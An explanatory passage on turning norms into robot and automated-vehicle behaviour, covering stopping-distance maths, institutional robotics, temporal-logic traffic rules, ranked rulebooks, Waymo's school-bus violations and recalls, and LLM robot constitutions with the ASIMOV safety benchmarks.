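With v = 1 m/s, τ = 0.5 s, b = 1 m/s² and e = 0.1 m, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 m. Suppose the cells are 1 m long, the robots are 0.6 m long, and the other robot stands in the middle of its cell. When the moving robot's centre crosses into the cell next to the other robot's, the gap between them is 0.9 m. A robot that applied the directive literally would start to react at that point and hit the other one.

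At 2 m/s the required distance grows to 3.1 m, which is more than the three cells an agent can observe. An oncoming robot also needs room to brake, so two identical robots need 2(vτ + v²/(2b)) + e between them, or 2.1 m at 1 m/s. If they detect each other at 3 m, they can stop in time only if neither drives faster than about 1.27 m/s. The ban on entering an occupied cell thus becomes a minimum distance and a speed limit, both of which depend on the floor. If a wet patch halves the deceleration, the robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.6 m to stop for a stationary one.

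### Robots with roles and institutions

Institutional robotics borrows from economics the idea that shared rules and roles can coordinate individuals. Pereira (2013), in *Advancing Social Interactions Among Robots*, represents each institution as a Petri net, a diagram in which transitions move tokens between places. A transition can move tokens only when every place that feeds it holds one. In a corridor institution, for example, the transition "enter" might need one token in "robot at the west entrance" and another in "west has right of way".

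Pereira extended Petri nets so that robots can execute them. An algorithm combines several institutions into one controller, and every robot runs a copy, so the team needs no central computer. The thesis applies this method to three tasks:

| Task | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in wireless contact as a swarm | Connectivity, dispersion, displacement | Reproduced the results of an existing controller |
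| Transport through a corridor | Trips completed, conflicts, trip duration | Institutional roles improved performance |
| Assembling pieces when individual and group interests conflict | Efficiency, and how well the team keeps its members operational | Institutions could improve both |

In the corridor task, which used teams of 7, 15 and 20 robots, a robot can take on the role of traffic regulator. It does the job of the traffic lights in the simulated corridor, but the team can reassign the role. A robot that directs traffic presumably carries nothing, so the role helps only if it saves the others more time than the team loses by having one fewer carrier. Pereira compared this arrangement with self-organised robots that had no such role, and tested whether robots could adjust together when the corridor's length changed.

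Pereira compared simulation with hardware in the swarm task, using 20 and 40 e-pucks (small wheeled laboratory robots) and the same numbers of simulated robots. The thesis reports good agreement between its models, its simulations and the real robots, but the measures describe the whole swarm. A simulation can correctly predict how far 40 robots spread out and still be wrong about whether two of them touch, which is what matters for a ban on collisions. The swarm task also did not show that institutions improve on other controllers, because its purpose was to match another controller.

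Roelofsen (2020), in *An Institutional Approach to Normative Distributed Robotics*, starts from norms in human language and translates them for particular robots, a step the thesis calls norm realization. For example, "Do not make people uncomfortable" might become a minimum distance for a wheeled robot and a lower voice for a talking one. Developers can then use the same norm on different robots without programming it into each behaviour. The thesis tested the approach on two types of robot, MBot and Pepper, in three case studies with mixed teams of humans and robots. The norms ranged from moving in a way people find comfortable to signalling intentions through gestures and sounds.

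Much of Roelofsen's work addressed problems that a grid simulation leaves out. One method lets a group of robots change its formation gradually to get past obstacles. Another keeps track of the robots' positions when communication fails by combining sensor data with their intended formation.

### Traffic rules as formulas

Road traffic is the largest practical case, because automated cars have to follow norms that legislators wrote for people. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. A program needs a number. If the follower drives at speed v and brakes at b, and the car ahead drives at u and brakes at c, the follower's stopping distance minus that of the car ahead gives

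d = vτ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Delay of 0.5 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 15 m |
| Delay of 1 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Delay of 1 s, follower brakes at only 6 m/s² | 49 m |
| As above, but the car ahead hits an obstacle and stops dead | 105 m |

The wording of the convention does not specify which row applies, so whoever formalises the rule has to decide how bad a case the follower must be ready for. Other cars would be likely to move into a gap of 105 m.

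Cars that cut in cause a further problem. "Always keep the safe distance" would put the follower in violation the moment another car pulled in front of it. A temporal-logic version can make an exception:

□((following ∧ ¬recent-cut-in) → gap ≥ d)

"Recent-cut-in" is true for, say, three seconds after the other car cuts in. Read literally, the exception would even let the follower accelerate during those three seconds, so the designer has to add a rule against that.

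Small differences between formulas can matter a great deal. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to remain stopped. Compare two translations:

- □(at-bus ∧ signals-on → ◇stopped)
- □(at-bus ∧ signals-on → (stopped U signals-off))

A car that stops briefly and then drives past the flashing lights satisfies the first formula but violates the second. "At-bus" also needs a careful definition, because a car cannot always stop in time. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car takes about 22 m to stop, so it cannot comply if the lights come on when it is 10 m away.

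### Ranked rules

A car cannot always satisfy every rule, so some engineers rank the rules in a list called a rulebook. The program scores each candidate path by how badly it violates each rule. In the simplest version, it compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. As with the priority levels that some planners use, no amount of saved time can outweigh a collision. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which leaves some choices open.

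Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus, and its software predicts that the car is blocking the bus:

| Rule, from highest to lowest rank | Stay stopped | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 0 | 0 |
| Remain stopped for a bus with its signals on | 0 | 1 |
| Do not impede buses and other priority vehicles | 1 | 0 |
| Make progress | 1 | 0 |

The paths tie on the first rule, so the car stays because of the second. If the order of the second and third rules were reversed, the car would drive on.

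### Cars that passed stopped school buses

In a similar case in September 2025, a robotaxi from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, passed a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped with its stop arm extended. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

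The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so. Waymo declined and said its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's account of the cause is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed in December for 3,067 vehicles:

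1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. Its software determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature meant to keep the car out of the way of such vehicles moved it on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature predated the violations, which began after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The fix stopped the software from putting "do not impede" above "remain stopped". This suggests that the priority was already wrong before the release but had not mattered, because the older prediction method did not bring the two norms into conflict at school buses. Checking for conflicts between norms might have revealed the fault before any violations occurred.

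Waymo installed the software fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district complained of five violations after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, but that cannot explain the violations in 2026. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

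One of these later cases had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The cause was a false report about whether the norm applied, not the ranking of norms, and the report came from the human who was supposed to catch such errors.

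Some of the causes are therefore better established than others. The specific explanation for the violations before the remedy comes from Waymo itself. The sequence of events on 12 January is known, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, including why the assistant answered wrongly. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it covers happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, and their causes have not yet been determined, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

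According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. Citations are an imperfect monitor because someone has to detect the violation, although Austin's buses have cameras on their stop arms. The company also points out that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and its recall report mentions no collisions from this fault. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that a good general record does not excuse a choice to keep putting schoolchildren in avoidable danger. A low injury rate is evidence about harm, but the law forbids passing the bus whether or not a child is hurt, partly because a driver may not see the child in time.

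On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### Constitutions for robots

A household robot would need too many safety rules for anyone to write a formula for each one. For example, it should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone who is allergic to them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) instead propose a constitution, which is a list of plain-language rules at the start of the model's prompt. The model checks whether an instruction violates the constitution and can name the rule it breaks.

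Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example, and Sermanet and colleagues recall a story in which they fail. A robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place moves closer to obey the order and backs away to protect itself, so it runs in circles, much like the corridor agent that kept stepping between cells 1 and 2.

Rather than begin with general laws, Sermanet and colleagues generate rules from particular dangers:

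1. A model looks at a photograph of an ordinary room and proposes a hazard to add, such as a chainsaw.
2. An image generator adds it.
3. The model writes situations, good and bad instructions, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One result is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A program merges the rules into a constitution and leaves out those that overlap or conflict with earlier ones.

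The model can then invent a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, and amend the rule to fix it. For example, a robot that may never injure a human could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model amends the rule to require the robot to minimise harm. After about ten rounds, the rules tend to become general and wordy.

To test constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark from such images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. A model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and the benchmark compares its answer with human judgements. The best generated constitution led to agreement in 84.3% of cases, more than human-written constitutions or no constitution. Amendments raised the score of one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Even with the best constitution, about one answer in six was wrong. Most of the benchmark also measures how a model classifies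 instructions, not what a robot does.

### Recognising a danger and acting in time

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to action. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested models on 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit. All the models date from 2025 or earlier:

| Task | Result |
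|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge what effect an action has on the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Point only to objects that respect a stated limit | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The last task resembles following a norm given in a prompt. The instructions might say that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg, and the model has to point to the objects in the picture that the robot can lift, estimating their weight from appearance. Limits that depended on the shape and type of the robot's gripper caused the most errors.

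In the videos, models had to identify the last moment when a robot could still prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. In the corridor, a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time, so an estimate that late would use up most of its 1.1 m stopping distance. Smaller and faster models generally scored lower, which is a problem because robots often need fast models. More reasoning time improved the results but also adds to the delay τ. Training on examples with written-out reasoning about physical limits produced models that beat all the larger ones on the safety tasks.

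The newer benchmark *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) questions the format of such tests, arguing that rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. It has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences. The longer tasks matter for norms like the school-bus law, since a car that had just stopped would have passed a single-moment test.

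### Written rules and verified limits

Sermanet and colleagues give several reasons for writing rules down in a constitution even if models already have common sense. Different models have learned different things, and a shared text gives them the same standard. People can read the text, object to it and change it. A factory may want robots to freeze when a person comes near, while a hospital needs them to work among people, and each can edit its own constitution. A written constitution does not guarantee that the model will apply it correctly. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are not for uses that require safety guarantees, and that a constitution is not enough if an attacker can tamper with the robot's camera images.

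A verified low-level limit gives a narrower guarantee. Engineers can prove that a small program that brakes whenever the gap falls to d will stop the robot before it touches a stationary obstacle, provided the values for delay, braking and measurement error are right. Like a shield, the program overrides whatever the planner or language model proposes. The proof does not depend on how a model interprets a sentence, and engineers can test its assumptions on the robot itself. Standards for industrial robots already cover limits on power and force.

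But the limit covers only what the formula includes. Waymo stated in its recall report that its systems for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while its cars drove past school buses. A collision limit could have worked perfectly in each of these incidents without preventing the violation. A constitution could contain the missing rule, but on 12 January the car already had the rule and lacked correct information about the bus.

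It therefore makes sense to use a constitution and verified limits for the jobs each can do. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions against a constitution before they reach the robot's body, though they built only part of it. Verified limits could sit below it and control speed, force and distance, where a late or wrong answer from the model does the most damage. The two can still conflict, because stopping is not always harmless. A robot that halts in a corridor blocks everyone behind it, and Waymo's cars had a feature for moving out of the way because a stationary car can hold up a bus. Designers therefore still need a norm for when a robot may move again after a braking limit stops it.
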